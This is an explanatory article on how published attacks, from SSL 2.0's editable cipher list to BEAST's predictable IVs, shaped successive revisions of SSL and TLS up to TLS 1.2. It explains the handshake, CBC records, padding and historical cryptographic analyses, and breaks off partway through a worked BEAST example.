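# How attacks drove the revision of SSL and TLS, from SSL 2.0 to TLS 1.2

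## How an SSL or TLS connection works and how it can fail

Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) and Transport Layer Security (TLS) are two names for one family of protocols that encrypt traffic between two programs, usually a web browser and a web server. Browsers use these protocols for web addresses that begin with "https". Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, released SSL in 1995. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes internet standards, then took over the design and renamed it TLS. Five public versions had appeared by 2008. From 2011 to 2016, researchers published a series of practical attacks on versions that shops, banks and mail providers were still using.

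TLS runs between an application protocol, such as HTTP for web pages, and TCP, the transport protocol that delivers bytes in order. Its two main parts are the handshake and the record layer. In the handshake, which opens the connection, the browser and server agree on a version, algorithms and keys. The record layer cuts the data into records, encrypts them and protects them against changes. The details below come mostly from the IETF's standard for TLS 1.2, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.2* (Dierks and Rescorla, 2008). Earlier TLS versions have a similar logical structure (van der Merwe, 2018, *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol*).

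### The handshake

When a customer opens the login page of an online shop, the browser first sends an unencrypted ClientHello message. It contains the newest protocol version the browser supports, 32 bytes of mostly random data and a list of cipher suites in order of preference. A cipher suite is a named set of algorithms for one connection. By default, TLS 1.2 requires support for the suite TLS_RSA_WITH_AES_128_CBC_SHA. This suite uses RSA to exchange keys and prove the server's identity, the AES cipher with a 128-bit key in a mode called CBC, and a checksum built on the hash function SHA-1. Some other suites in the standard provide no encryption, and some leave the server unauthenticated.

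The shop's server answers with a ServerHello, which contains one suite from the browser's list, another 32 bytes of its own and the lower of the two sides' newest version numbers. The server also sends its certificate, a document in which a certificate authority (an organisation that browsers trust for this purpose) vouches that a certain public key belongs to the shop. The two sides now need a shared secret, called the premaster secret, and TLS 1.2 offers two main ways to get one.

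With RSA, the browser generates 46 random bytes, puts the version number it offered in front of them, and encrypts all 48 bytes with the public key from the certificate. Only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt the result. But anyone who steals that key years later can decrypt every recorded session that relied on it.

With Diffie-Hellman, the server picks a large prime p, a base g and a secret exponent x. It sends p, g and g^x mod p, together with a signature over these values and the two sides' random data. The browser checks the signature, picks its own secret exponent y and returns g^y mod p. Each side raises the number it receives to its own exponent, and both arrive at g^(xy) mod p. An onlooker sees p, g and the two powers, but would have to recover an exponent from them, which is infeasible if p is large enough. The server chooses p, so the browser should check its size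 against any local policy, as Dierks and Rescorla recommend. If both sides use fresh exponents each time and then discard them, a later theft of the server's private key does not expose old sessions, a property called forward secrecy.

Browser and server next feed the premaster secret into a pseudorandom function (PRF), which stretches a secret into as many random-looking bytes as the protocol needs:

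master secret = PRF(premaster secret, "master secret", client random + server random)

The plus sign means joining end to end. Both sides use the master secret to derive separate encryption keys and checksum keys for each direction of traffic.

Up to this point somebody on the network path could have altered the messages, for instance by deleting the strong suites from the browser's list. The Finished messages exist to catch that. Each side sends one, as its first message under the new keys, and it normally contains 12 bytes computed as follows:

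PRF(master secret, label, Hash(all handshake messages so far))

The label used to compute each Finished message is "client finished" or "server finished". If the browser's and server's records of the handshake messages differ, their hashes also differ and they end the connection. To hide tampering, an attacker has to forge both Finished messages, which requires the master secret.

That is the main defence against a downgrade attack, in which someone makes two parties use a weaker version or algorithm than the strongest they both support. It works only if the master secret stays secret until the handshake is over, even when the attacker has forced the two sides to use the weakest key exchange they both accept. Dierks and Rescorla write that the system is "only as strong as the weakest key exchange and authentication algorithm supported". They also caution application developers against relying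 on TLS to negotiate the strongest connection possible between two parties.

Two variants of the handshake matter for later attacks. In resumption, the browser names an earlier session and the two sides reuse its master secret with new random values, skipping the key exchange and going almost straight to the Finished messages. Renegotiation is a complete new handshake inside an existing encrypted connection, for example when the server decides to ask the customer for a certificate too.

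### From message to encrypted record

Each record holds at most 16,384 bytes of data. The record layer can first compress the data, if the two sides agreed to that, and then adds a message authentication code (MAC), a keyed checksum that reveals tampering. The sender computes the MAC over the data, the record's type, version and length, and a sequence number that both sides track but never send. Nobody can produce a valid MAC for altered data without the MAC key, and the sequence number lets the receiver detect dropped, repeated or reordered records.

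The cipher does the encrypting, and TLS before 2008 knew two types. A stream cipher such as RC4 turns the key into a long run of random-looking bytes, the keystream, and combines it with the data by XOR, an operation on bits that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. Applying the same keystream again restores the data. A block cipher works on chunks of fixed size: 8 bytes for the older Triple DES, 16 for AES. On its own it turns equal chunks into equal ciphertext, so patterns in the data would show through. Cipher block chaining, or CBC mode, removes the patterns by mixing each block of plaintext with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it:

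C_i = E(P_i XOR C_(i-1))

Here P_i is the i-th block of plaintext, C_i is its ciphertext, and E is the block cipher under the secret key. The first block has no previous ciphertext block to mix in, so the sender uses an initialization vector (IV), which an attacker must not be able to predict. SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 used the last ciphertext block of the previous record as the next IV, while later versions send a new IV with every record.

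To decrypt, the receiver reverses the steps:

P_i = D(C_i) XOR C_(i-1)

where D undoes E. It follows from this formula that CBC mode does not protect data against changes. If an attacker flips one bit of C_(i-1) on its way, the same bit of P_i flips at the other end, at the cost of turning P_(i-1) into garbage. Detecting that is the job of the MAC.

CBC mode also needs whole blocks, and a message rarely fills its last one, so the sender adds padding, which consists of filler bytes and then one byte that gives their number. In SSL 3.0 and the CBC suites of TLS up to 1.2, the sender computes the MAC, then pads, then encrypts.

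For example, a record might contain a single line of a browser's request, "Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42", which is 28 bytes long. (A real request has more lines.) The mandatory suite of TLS 1.2 adds a 20-byte MAC, and the length byte brings the total to 49. The next multiple of 16 is 64, so the sender adds 15 bytes of filler. TLS requires every filler byte to hold the padding length, which is 15 here.

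| Block | Plaintext before encryption |
|---|---|
| P_1 | "Cookie: SID=31d4" |
| P_2 | "d96e407aad42", then the first 4 bytes of the MAC |
| P_3 | the other 16 bytes of the MAC |
| P_4 | 15 filler bytes and the length byte, all with the value 15 |

The sender encrypts the four blocks in CBC mode and puts an unencrypted five-byte header in front that gives the record's type, version and length, so an eavesdropper can see how long the record is but not what it contains.

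The receiver reverses these steps. It decrypts the blocks, reads the last byte, checks and removes the padding, and only then can locate and verify the MAC. The MAC does not cover the padding, and the receiver has to act on the padding before it knows whether the record is genuine. Attackers later exploited this to attack CBC records. SSL 3.0 has even looser padding rules. *The SSL Protocol Version 3.0* (Freier, 2011), the specification as the IETF later published it as a historical document, limits the padding to less than one block but does not specify the values of the filler bytes. Fifteen of the sixteen bytes in P_4 could therefore have any value.

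TLS 1.2 added the option of authenticated encryption with associated data (AEAD), which encrypts data and protects it against tampering in one construction, without a separate MAC.

### What a session cookie is worth

The line in the example is a realistic target. HTTP treats each request largely in isolation, so a shop needs a way to recognise a customer who has already logged in. After the login, the server sends the browser a short string, the session cookie, and the browser returns it with every later request. The server uses this string to find the customer's session in its records. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), the IETF's cookie standard, uses the string above as an example of a session identifier.

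Anyone who presents the cookie's string gets the session. A thief doesn't need the password, because the server checked it before issuing the cookie and has no sure way to tell a copied cookie from the original. Encrypting or signing the cookie's contents doesn't prevent this, since the thief can replay the encrypted or signed string unchanged. Barth suggests two weeks as a reasonable lifetime for a session identifier, so a stolen one could work for up to two weeks.

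Barth describes how an attacker can steal a webmail cookie without breaking any cryptography. The attack works when the server does not set the cookie's Secure attribute, which restricts it to encrypted connections. An attacker on the network redirects one of the browser's requests to the server's unencrypted address, the browser sends the cookie in plain text, and the attacker replays it to read the victim's mail. If the server does set the attribute, the attacker has to extract the cookie from the TLS records, as BEAST and CRIME did in 2011 and 2012, drawing wide attention to TLS.

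### Where the attacker stands

An eavesdropper can only read and record traffic. In the early days of SSL, the obvious threat was an eavesdropper stealing credit card numbers. *An Overview of SSL (version 2)* (Shostack, 1995) estimated the cost of such a theft when the connection used the 40-bit keys that US export rules favoured. A $1,500 PC could find a key by trial and error in a month or several months. At twelve keys a year, each stolen card number would cost as little as $125, with almost no risk to the thief.

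A man in the middle controls a point on the path, such as a wireless hotspot or a router, and can read, change, drop, replay and insert messages. TLS is designed to withstand this attacker. Dierks and Rescorla assume the attacker can tamper with traffic at will and has substantial computing power, but cannot get secrets from outside the protocol.

In the most powerful of the three positions, the attacker is a man in the middle who can also run script in the victim's browser. The victim only has to open a page that the attacker controls, or any unencrypted page into which the attacker can insert JavaScript. The script then makes the browser send requests to the shop, and browsers traditionally attach the shop's cookie to such requests even when another site caused them. The script cannot read the cookie, but it can trigger thousands of requests that each contain it, and it can choose part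 of their text, such as the path in the web address. Adding a character to the path shifts the cookie by one byte, so the attacker can choose where the boundary between two blocks falls within it. Meanwhile the attacker's machine on the network collects the encrypted requests.

### Three kinds of flaw

A flaw in the specification affects every correct implementation. BEAST, for example, exploited the predictable IVs that TLS 1.0 required for its CBC suites. Properly fixing such a flaw takes a new version of the protocol, which helps only once both ends of a connection support it. Until then, vendors have to find workarounds.

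A flaw in one implementation is an ordinary software bug. *Summarizing Known Attacks on Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram TLS (DTLS)* (Sheffer, Holz and Saint-Andre, 2015) cites Heartbleed, a missing bounds check that affected a large part of the internet in April 2014, and Python 2's standard HTTP libraries, which did not validate the server's certificate by default. The maintainers can fix a bug like this with an update, without any change at the other end of the connection.

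Leaving an obsolete option enabled is a configuration problem. The 2014 POODLE attack worked against SSL 3.0, which browsers and servers still accepted fifteen years after TLS 1.0 replaced it. The TLS 1.2 standard advises clients not to support SSL 2.0 but still permits servers to accept opening messages in the SSL 2.0 format. An administrator can switch off an old option in minutes, but that locks out every customer whose software supports nothing newer.

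Some failures do not fit under a single heading. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that a server gives away RSA-encrypted secrets if it reveals whether a decrypted message had the right format. Ten years later, in the TLS 1.2 specification, Dierks and Rescorla acknowledged that a more resistant format existed but kept the old one for compatibility. They told implementers to hide the error by continuing the handshake with a random premaster secret. A server that still reveals whether the format was right has a bug, but the specification made that bug easy to introduce.

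## The five versions from SSL 2.0 to TLS 1.2

### SSL 2.0

Netscape never released its first version of SSL, which was quickly found to have cryptographic flaws. SSL 2.0, the first version that customers used, shipped with the Netscape 1.1 browser in 1995. Hickman published the design in *The SSL Protocol* (1995), an Internet-Draft, which is a working document that expires after six months.

US export law shaped the protocol from the start. Shostack explained in May 1995 that Netscape offered the RC4 cipher with 40-bit keys because the State Department automatically approved that combination for export. He thought SSL 2.0 protected well against man-in-the-middle attacks, and listed several design points to improve, none of which suggested an immediate attack.

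That judgement did not last long. In 1996, David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, and Bruce Schneier of Counterpane Systems circulated a paper that was mainly about SSL 3.0 but also listed the flaws they had noticed in SSL 2.0. The revised version, *Analysis of the SSL 3.0 protocol* (Wagner and Schneier, 1997), describes four such flaws.

In export modes, SSL 2.0 cut both the encryption and authentication keys to 40 bits. Wagner and Schneier call shortening the authentication keys unnecessary. Anyone who found such a key by trial and error could forge records as well as read them. The MAC itself was also weak, although encrypting it along with the data seemed to stop attacks.

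An attacker could also delete data from the end of a record, because the MAC covered the data and the padding but not the header field that gave the padding's length. If a record ended in three bytes of padding and an attacker changed the length field to eight, the receiver would compute the MAC over the same bytes, find it correct, and then discard eight bytes, five of which were data.

The most serious flaw was that an attacker could edit the list of cipher suites. Browser and server sent their lists unencrypted, and the messages that ended the handshake confirmed only a connection identifier and a random challenge. A man in the middle could therefore delete the strong suites and force both sides to use the weakest they shared, such as a 40-bit one, without either noticing.

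### Microsoft's PCT and Netscape's SSL 3.0

In September 1995, while Netscape and Microsoft were fighting over the browser market, Microsoft drafted its own revision of SSL 2.0, called Private Communication Technology (PCT). Benaloh, Lampson and colleagues (1995) wrote in *The PCT Protocol* that it corrected or improved on several of SSL's weaknesses. But Hettinga (1995), in *N$ SSL vs M$ PCT*, circulated a mailing-list post whose writer thought Microsoft wanted to "own" the market for internet security software.

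Commercial rivalry and real flaws in SSL 2.0 could both have motivated PCT. Dan Simon, one of its designers, had discovered independently of Wagner and Schneier that an attacker could edit SSL 2.0's cipher list. Wagner and Schneier credit PCT with countering some of SSL 2.0's flaws. Microsoft continued to develop PCT, and *The Private Communication Technology Protocol* (Simon, 1996) set out version 2.0 in April 1996, but only Microsoft's browser and web server supported the protocol.

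Netscape also wanted to repair SSL 2.0, without letting Microsoft take over the standard. The cryptographer Paul Kocher designed SSL 3.0 with Netscape's Alan Freier and Philip Karlton, and Netscape shipped it in 1996. It departed further from SSL 2.0 than PCT did. The Finished messages in SSL 3.0 covered the handshake, including the cipher lists, and its MAC keys had at least 128 bits even in export modes. Its MAC was an early form of HMAC, which was built on a hash function and backed by some theoretical evidence of security. SSL 3.0 also let browsers and servers agree on keys with Diffie-Hellman.

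SSL 3.0 servers would still have to accept SSL 2.0 connections for a while, so a man in the middle could rewrite an SSL 3.0 hello message to look like an SSL 2.0 one and exploit the older version's flaws. Kocher devised a defence that used the random filler bytes in an RSA-encrypted message. A browser that supported SSL 3.0 would put a fixed pattern in some of those bytes whenever it used SSL 2.0. A server that also supported SSL 3.0 would recognise the pattern and refuse the connection, while old browsers, whose filler was random, could still connect. The defence worked because RSA was the only key exchange in SSL 2.0.

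### Wagner and Schneier on SSL 3.0

Wagner and Schneier examined the record layer and the handshake separately. They judged the record layer by a rule they called the Horton principle, after the Dr. Seuss character: "authenticate what was meant, not what was said." A MAC over the data is not enough if the receiver also relies on unprotected information to interpret that data. SSL 2.0 broke this rule by leaving the padding length unauthenticated, and checking the protocol against the rule would have exposed the flaw.

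They then followed a record through the receiver's steps, from ciphertext to application data, and noted everything the receiver relied on: keys, IV, cipher type, compression method, content type, version and length. Only the version field in the record header lacked protection, a gap they considered minor. TLS later included the version in the MAC.

In their notes on this exercise, they recorded that SSL 3.0 chains its IVs from one record to the next, but they did not treat this as a weakness. The Horton principle concerns values that an attacker can change, whereas a chained IV is a problem because an attacker knows it in advance. BEAST exploited this in 2011. They also assumed that the MAC authenticated the whole encrypted fragment, but it did not cover the padding.

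They also came close to that second problem in another way. Steven Bellovin had recently published attacks on IPsec, a protocol that encrypts internet traffic at a lower level. One targeted a message whose last block held a single unknown byte followed by random padding. The attacker replaced that block with a ciphertext block whose plaintext was known, then watched how the receiver responded. The receiver sent an acknowledgement if the guess was right; otherwise the TCP checksum failed and it silently dropped the packet. The attacker could find the byte with about 256 known blocks and 256 trials.

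Wagner and Schneier saw no obvious way to do this to SSL, but admitted that its record format resembled the vulnerable IPsec format and that a modified attack might conceivably work. They thought web servers were probably safe because servers rarely encrypted such short blocks. They found no active attack on the confidentiality of SSL 3.0's record layer, but warned that eavesdroppers could tell which page somebody was reading from the length of an encrypted request and its reply, an observation they credited to Bennet Yee. They recommended random-length padding for all ciphers, but stream ciphers still had none in TLS 1.2.

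The handshake fared worse. After negotiating keys, each side sends a one-byte "change cipher spec" message, which tells the other to start using them, and then its Finished message. For what the paper calls "peculiar non-security reasons", the Finished messages did not cover the change-cipher-spec message. Wagner and Schneier built an attack on that omission, for connections that used a MAC but no encryption:

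1. The attacker deletes the change-cipher-spec messages in both directions, so neither side starts checking MACs on incoming records.
2. The browser and server send their Finished messages with a MAC attached. The attacker strips it off and forwards the rest, which each side accepts.
3. The attacker then strips the MAC from every later record and alters the data at will.

Encryption with a strong key defeats the attack, because the receiver expects an unencrypted Finished message and the attacker can't produce one. With a 40-bit key, the attacker would have had to find the key while the connection was open, which most attackers in the 1990s couldn't do. The simplest fix was to reject any Finished message that arrived before a change-cipher-spec message. Even a beta version of SSLRef, Netscape's own reference code, lacked this check, and an implementer added it after learning of the attack.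 Wagner and Schneier also suggested including the change-cipher-spec message in the Finished calculation, which would have protected implementations that lacked the check but required a change to the specification.

Their other main attack broke the encryption completely. In some suites, the SSL 3.0 server sends temporary public values for the key exchange and signs them with its long-term key. The values could belong either to Diffie-Hellman or to a temporary RSA key, and the signature did not cover the field that distinguished the two. An attacker could therefore pass off one kind as the other:

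1. The browser asks for temporary RSA. The attacker changes the request to Diffie-Hellman on its way to the server, and changes the server's answer back.
2. The server sends a prime p, a base g and its public value, with a valid signature. The browser reads p as an RSA modulus and g as an RSA exponent.
3. The browser encrypts its premaster secret k with these values and sends k^g mod p.
4. The attacker computes k by taking a g-th root modulo p. With a real RSA modulus, the product of two secret primes, this would be infeasible, but modulo a prime it is easy.
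5. The attacker completes an ordinary Diffie-Hellman exchange with the server, using an exponent of the attacker's own choosing.

The attacker now knows the secrets on both sides and can forge both Finished messages, so the handshake's main defence fails. SSLRef would have resisted the attack because it carefully checked parameter lengths. But the specification did not require this check, so other correct implementations could have been vulnerable.

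Wagner and Schneier nonetheless called SSL 3.0 a valuable contribution and thought its flaws easy to correct without changing its basic structure. This one could be corrected by signing the type of key exchange along with the values. Twelve years after their first warning, TLS 1.2 still did not sign the type. The signature that Dierks and Rescorla specify covers only both sides' random values and the Diffie-Hellman parameters. TLS 1.2 did stop sending temporary RSA keys, which closed the original route of attack. Van der Merwe writes that later designers seem to have forgotten or ignored the warning, an early hint of the attacks that returned with Logjam in 2015.

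### Checking SSL 3.0 by computer

In *Finite-State Analysis of SSL 3.0*, Stanford researchers Mitchell, Shmatikov and Stern (1998) searched for attacks on the SSL 3.0 handshake using Murphi, a tool that explores every state a small model of a system can reach. Their model included an intruder who controls the network and can intercept, replay and recombine messages. They specified conditions that had to hold in every state, such as that the intruder never learns the shared secret, and Murphi reported any sequence of steps that broke one.

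The researchers had trouble seeing what each part of the SSL messages was for, so they started with a bare protocol, used the tool to find an attack, added the part of SSL that stopped it, and ran the tool again.

| Protocol | What they added | Attack on the result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing yet: hello messages, the server's public key, an encrypted secret | The intruder substitutes another public key and reads the secret |
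| B | A certificate for the server's key | The intruder poses as the client |
| C | A client certificate and signature | The intruder edits version numbers and cipher preferences |
| D | A check of versions and preferences under the new keys | The intruder relays a client's messages under the intruder's own name |
| E | A check of all handshake messages | The intruder replays an old session |
| F | Fresh random values | The intruder delays the final check to gain time to break a weak key |
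| Z | A rule that each side waits for the other's check | None in the full handshake |

In the attack on C, the attacker could edit the cipher list, as in SSL 2.0, and could also force the version rollback that Kocher had tried to prevent. The attack on F relied on a literal reading of the SSL 3.0 draft, which allowed each side to send data before receiving the other's Finished message. It worked only if the key exchange was weak enough to break in real time, and Mitchell and colleagues knew of no implementation that offered one that weak.

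With session resumption allowed, the tool found two anomalies. One was another delay of the Finished messages, which appeared harmless because resumption exchanges no new secret. In the other, an intruder could make two SSL 3.0 parties resume their session under SSL 2.0. The defence against version rollback depended on a mark sent with the encrypted secret, and a resumed session sends no such secret. Wagner and Schneier had suspected a problem with resumption and recommended that servers keep the session records of the two versions separate.

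The largest model had two clients and one server, with at most two simultaneous sessions per server and one resumption per session. The search covered 193,000 states and took just under eight hours on a 120 MHz Pentium PC. It was exhaustive within those limits but could not rule out attacks that needed more participants.

The model also excluded whole classes of attack. It treated encryption as perfect and keys as indivisible, so its intruder could not exploit a mathematical weakness or learn half of a secret. It did not include probability, and it covered the handshake but not the record layer. Attacks on chained IVs or padding recover a message bit by bit or byte by byte from encrypted records, so the model could not represent them. Mitchell and colleagues made the general point that low-level properties of the cryptography often break protocols that look correct at a higher level.

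### TLS 1.0

Others in the industry did not want two competing protocols. Consensus Development, which wrote a reference implementation of SSL 3.0 under contract to Netscape, hosted a meeting between Netscape and Microsoft. The two companies agreed to support a common standard that the IETF would develop openly. They also agreed that SSL 3.0 would be changed slightly and renamed, so that the IETF would not appear to be simply approving Netscape's design.

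Tim Dierks of Consensus Development edited the text. His March 1997 draft, *TLS 1.0* (Dierks, 1997), described the protocol as "strictly based" on SSL 3.0. The final standard, *The TLS Protocol Version 1.0* (Dierks and Allen, 1999), was published in January 1999 as RFC 2246, one of the numbered documents in which the IETF publishes its standards. It lists extensibility among its goals, so that people could add new encryption methods without creating a new protocol and risking new weaknesses. That was a sensible reason to revise an existing design, but building on SSL 3.0 also carried its weaknesses forward.

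TLS 1.0 adopted the standard form of HMAC and specified the values of the padding bytes. According to van der Merwe, it already included a two-paragraph note that advised continuing with a random premaster secret to counter Bleichenbacher's attack.

TLS 1.0 kept the chained IV, although the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway had pointed out the underlying problem in 1995. It also kept export suites and the practice of computing the MAC before encrypting. *Encrypt-then-MAC for Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS)* (Gutmann, 2014) explains that people considered that order secure in the mid-1990s. TLS 1.0 also had separate error messages, called alerts, for a record that decrypted badly and a record whose MAC was wrong.

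### TLS 1.1

In 2002, Serge Vaudenay showed that those separate alerts could let an attacker gradually recover the plaintext by altering records and learning whether their padding was valid. Brice Canvel and colleagues then showed that hiding the alerts was not enough, because a server that stopped at bad padding answered sooner than one that went on to compute the MAC.

The next version appeared as RFC 4346 in April 2006, seven years after TLS 1.0. Dierks and Rescorla (2006), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.1*, describe it as containing "some small security improvements", along with clarifications and editorial changes. Its main repair was an explicit IV for every CBC record. In the simplest method, the sender generates a random block R, sends it with the record and uses it to encrypt the first block of plaintext:

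C_1 = E(P_1 XOR R)

Another method let programmers keep most of their old code. The sender puts R in front of the plaintext and encrypts as before, starting from L, the last ciphertext block of the previous record:

C_0 = E(R XOR L)

C_1 = E(P_1 XOR C_0)

The attacker knows L but not R, so cannot predict C_0, which acts as the new IV. The receiver decrypts everything and discards the first block. Either method adds one block to each record. The sender must also have the record's entire plaintext before transmitting any ciphertext, since otherwise an attacker could see the IV in time to choose the data that follows it.

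TLS 1.1 contradicted itself on padding errors. One passage required servers to respond to bad padding with bad_record_mac, the same alert as for a wrong MAC. The next passage still allowed decryption_failed, followed by a note that distinguishing the two alerts might permit attacks. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2006) shows that Alfred Hoenes reported the problem on 29 May 2006, within two months of TLS 1.1's publication. His report was verified in October 2009, more than a year after TLS 1.2 had banned decryption_failed.

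To prevent timing attacks, TLS 1.1 required servers to take essentially the same time whether or not the padding was correct. Dierks and Rescorla suggested that a server finding bad padding should assume there was none and compute the MAC anyway. They acknowledged that this left a small timing difference, because a MAC over more data takes longer, but did not believe that anybody could exploit it. *Weaknesses and countermeasures*, in the manual of the open-source TLS library GnuTLS, lists the separate alerts, the timing and the chained IV as problems that TLS 1.1 solved. In 2013, however, the Lucky Thirteen attack exploited the remaining timing difference.

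TLS 1.1 also dropped the export suites. The change history in *TLS*, a late draft of the standard (Dierks and Rescorla, 2005), dates the removal to 3 December 2004. However, servers that still offered TLS 1.0 could keep the suites, and the IETF did not declare that version historic until 2021, according to its record for *The TLS Protocol Version 1.0*.

### TLS 1.2

By 2008 the hash functions were the most pressing concern. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and Hongbo Yu had published a way to find collisions in MD5, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. For RSA signatures, TLS 1.1 joined an MD5 hash and a SHA-1 hash and signed the pair, so a forger relying on a collision needed two inputs that collided under both functions. Earlier versions of TLS had built MD5 and SHA-1 into the protocol, so replacing either one required changing the protocol.

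TLS 1.2, published as RFC 5246 in August 2008, made the hash functions negotiable. A browser can list the combinations of hash and signature algorithm it accepts, and each signature names the one it uses. If the browser sends no list, the server assumes SHA-1. Each cipher suite also determines the pseudorandom function that derives the keys, and all suites in the standard use one based on SHA-256. The change let people move to stronger hashes, but it also allowed signatures based on MD5 alone, which earlier versions had ruled out by pairing MD5 with SHA-1. The SLOTH attack exploited this in 2016.

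The other main addition was AEAD. An AEAD cipher takes a key, a nonce, the plaintext and additional data, which in TLS consists of the sequence number and the record's type, version and length. Decryption returns either the plaintext or a single error, so the receiver has no separate padding check whose result could leak. The cipher also authenticates the additional data, as the Horton principle requires.

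AEAD was optional in TLS 1.2, and the mandatory suite still used CBC. Dierks and Rescorla now prohibited the decryption_failed alert, but repeated the 2006 note about the small timing difference almost word for word. They removed the old DES and IDEA ciphers and kept RC4. When the IETF approved the text, it reported that at least one prototype of an earlier draft existed and that several other vendors planned to implement the standard.

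| Version | Designers | Main fixes | Flaws it had or kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 2.0 (1995) | Netscape | First released version, after the abandoned SSL 1.0 | 40-bit MAC keys in export modes, weak MAC, unprotected padding length, editable cipher list |
| SSL 3.0 (1996) | Netscape, with Kocher | Finished messages that cover the cipher lists, MAC keys of at least 128 bits | Chained IV, MAC before encryption, unspecified padding bytes, export suites, unsigned key-exchange type |
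| TLS 1.0 (1999) | IETF; Dierks and Allen | Standard HMAC, fixed padding bytes, advice against Bleichenbacher's attack | Chained IV, MAC before encryption, separate alerts, export suites, unsigned key-exchange type |
| TLS 1.1 (2006) | IETF; Dierks and Rescorla | Explicit IV, a common alert for padding and MAC errors, no export suites | MAC before encryption, small timing difference, built-in MD5 and SHA-1 |
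| TLS 1.2 (2008) | IETF; Dierks and Rescorla | Optional AEAD suites, negotiable hashes, ban on the decryption_failed alert | CBC suites with MAC before encryption, small timing difference, MD5 signatures, RC4, unsigned key-exchange type |

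## BEAST and predictable initialization vectors

SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 use the last ciphertext block of each CBC record as the IV for the next, so anyone who watches the connection knows each new IV before the sender uses it. An attacker who can also choose what the sender encrypts next can test guesses about earlier plaintext. In 2011 Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo used this flaw to steal login cookies from a browser, in an attack they called BEAST.

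### The guess test

Suppose the attacker suspects that an earlier plaintext block P_i had the value x. The sender encrypted that block as

C_i = E(P_i XOR C_(i-1))

and the attacker has copied both C_i and C_(i-1) from the network. Let C_(j-1) be the last ciphertext block sent so far, which will serve as the next IV. The attacker gets the sender to encrypt the following as the first block of the next record:

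P_j = x XOR C_(i-1) XOR C_(j-1)

The sender mixes in the IV, and the two copies of C_(j-1) cancel out:

C_j = E(P_j XOR C_(j-1)) = E(x XOR C_(i-1))

C_j equals C_i if and only if x is the right guess, because a block cipher under one key gives each input its own output. The attacker can therefore confirm or rule out one guess with each comparison, without knowing the key or exploiting a weakness in the cipher.

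The test is limited in practice because the attacker has to guess a whole block at once, and an 8-byte block of random data has 2^64 possible values. The attacker also has to control the first block of a new record on the victim's own connection.

### Sixteen years of warnings

The problem underlying BEAST was public before SSL 3.0 shipped. In *Problems with Proposed IP Cryptography*, a June 1995 draft, Rogaway warned the designers of IPsec that CBC mode is insecure if an attacker can predict the IV before choosing the plaintext.

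On 6 February 2002, Dai (2002) described the guess test for SSH, a remote login protocol that also chained its IVs, in *an attack against SSH2 protocol*. SSH had some accidental protection because each packet began with an encrypted length field. The attacker therefore could not choose the whole first block and would have to wait for at least 2^16 packets on average for a chance to test a guess. Dai still wanted the protocol fixed, and suggested that users consider switching to RC4 in the meantime.

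Two days later Bodo Möller, a cryptographer who worked on the TLS library OpenSSL, replied in *Re: an attack against SSH2 protocol* (2002) that the attack also applied to TLS. He added that a recent security proof by Hugo Krawczyk did not cover the real protocol, because it assumed a random IV each time. TLS also lacked SSH's accidental protection, because its record header is unencrypted and the first encrypted block therefore begins with application data.

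Möller proposed a defence that needed no change to the standard. The sender would send an empty record before each record of real data. An empty record still contains a MAC and padding, which encrypt to blocks the attacker cannot predict. The last of those blocks becomes the IV for the real data.

OpenSSL adopted this in version 0.9.6d on 9 May 2002. Internet Explorer and some other programs rejected empty records, although the standard allowed them, so version 0.9.6e, released on 30 July, let applications switch the defence off. Möller's summary of the problem, OpenSSL's *Security of CBC Ciphersuites in SSL/TLS* (2004), played down the danger, calling such attacks "not really feasible" for most application protocols.

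Gregory Bard of the University of Maryland disagreed in two papers, published in 2004 and 2006. The second, *A Challenging but Feasible Blockwise-Adaptive Chosen-Plaintext Attack on SSL*, considers a victim whose traffic all passes through a single encrypted tunnel to a web proxy or virtual private network. The victim opens a game written as a Java applet, a small program that runs inside the browser. The applet sends the attacker's chosen blocks through the same tunnel as the victim's banking data, while an accomplice machine on the local network reports the ciphertext.

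Bard estimated that each guess would take about 1.5 seconds, which allowed 600 guesses in a fifteen-minute game. That might be enough to identify one company from a list of stocks, but a four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so an attacker making 100 guesses would find it only 1% of the time. If a block boundary fell in the middle of the PIN, the attacker could guess the two halves separately. Each half has only 100 possible values, so an attacker making 50 guesses at each would find the whole PIN 25% of the time.

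Bard treated the position of the boundary as luck. He said the paper's purpose was to disprove the "myth" that such attacks were infeasible, and urged people to move to TLS 1.1 or a patched OpenSSL. The idea circulated, but nobody had published a working exploit. In a mailing-list message, *More info in my AES128-CBC question*, Simon (2007) quotes an earlier remark that a browser plugin could insert data into an SSL session and might cause a leak.

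### Leaving one byte to guess

Rizzo had the idea for BEAST in December 2010 while reading Möller's summary on the OpenSSL site. Duong wrote some tests and concluded that the attack could not work in browsers. According to *BEAST* (2011), a post on his vnhacker blog, he realised in April 2011 that the tests had been wrong. By 13 May he and Rizzo had a draft paper, *Here Come The ⊕ Ninjas* (2011).

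BEAST's main addition to earlier work was to vary the length of the text in front of the secret, shifting the block boundaries until a block contains only one unknown byte. One byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker needs about 128 guesses on average.

Take the cookie "SID=31d4d96e407aad42" and a cipher with 8-byte blocks, such as Triple DES. The attacker makes the browser request the path "/AA" from the shop. To keep the example short, assume that the cookie line comes straight after the request line. (Real requests have other lines in between, but the attacker can usually predict them and adjust the path's length to suit.)

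| Block | Plaintext |
|---|---|
| P_1 | "POST /AA" |
| P_2 | " HTTP/1." |
| P_3 | "1", a two-byte line break, "Cooki" |
| P_4 | "e: SID=3" |

The attacker knows the first seven bytes of P_4 and wants the eighth. For each candidate character g, they set x to "e: SID=" followed by g and run the guess test against C_4. The next table shows the last byte of each block for two guesses, in hexadecimal, with invented ciphertext values. The characters "3" and "7" have the codes 33 and 37.

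| Last byte of | Original block P_4 | Guess "7" | Guess "3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext given to the browser | 33 | AC | 47 |
| Previous ciphertext block | 5A | C1 | 2E |
| Cipher input (XOR of the two) | 69 | 6D | 69 |

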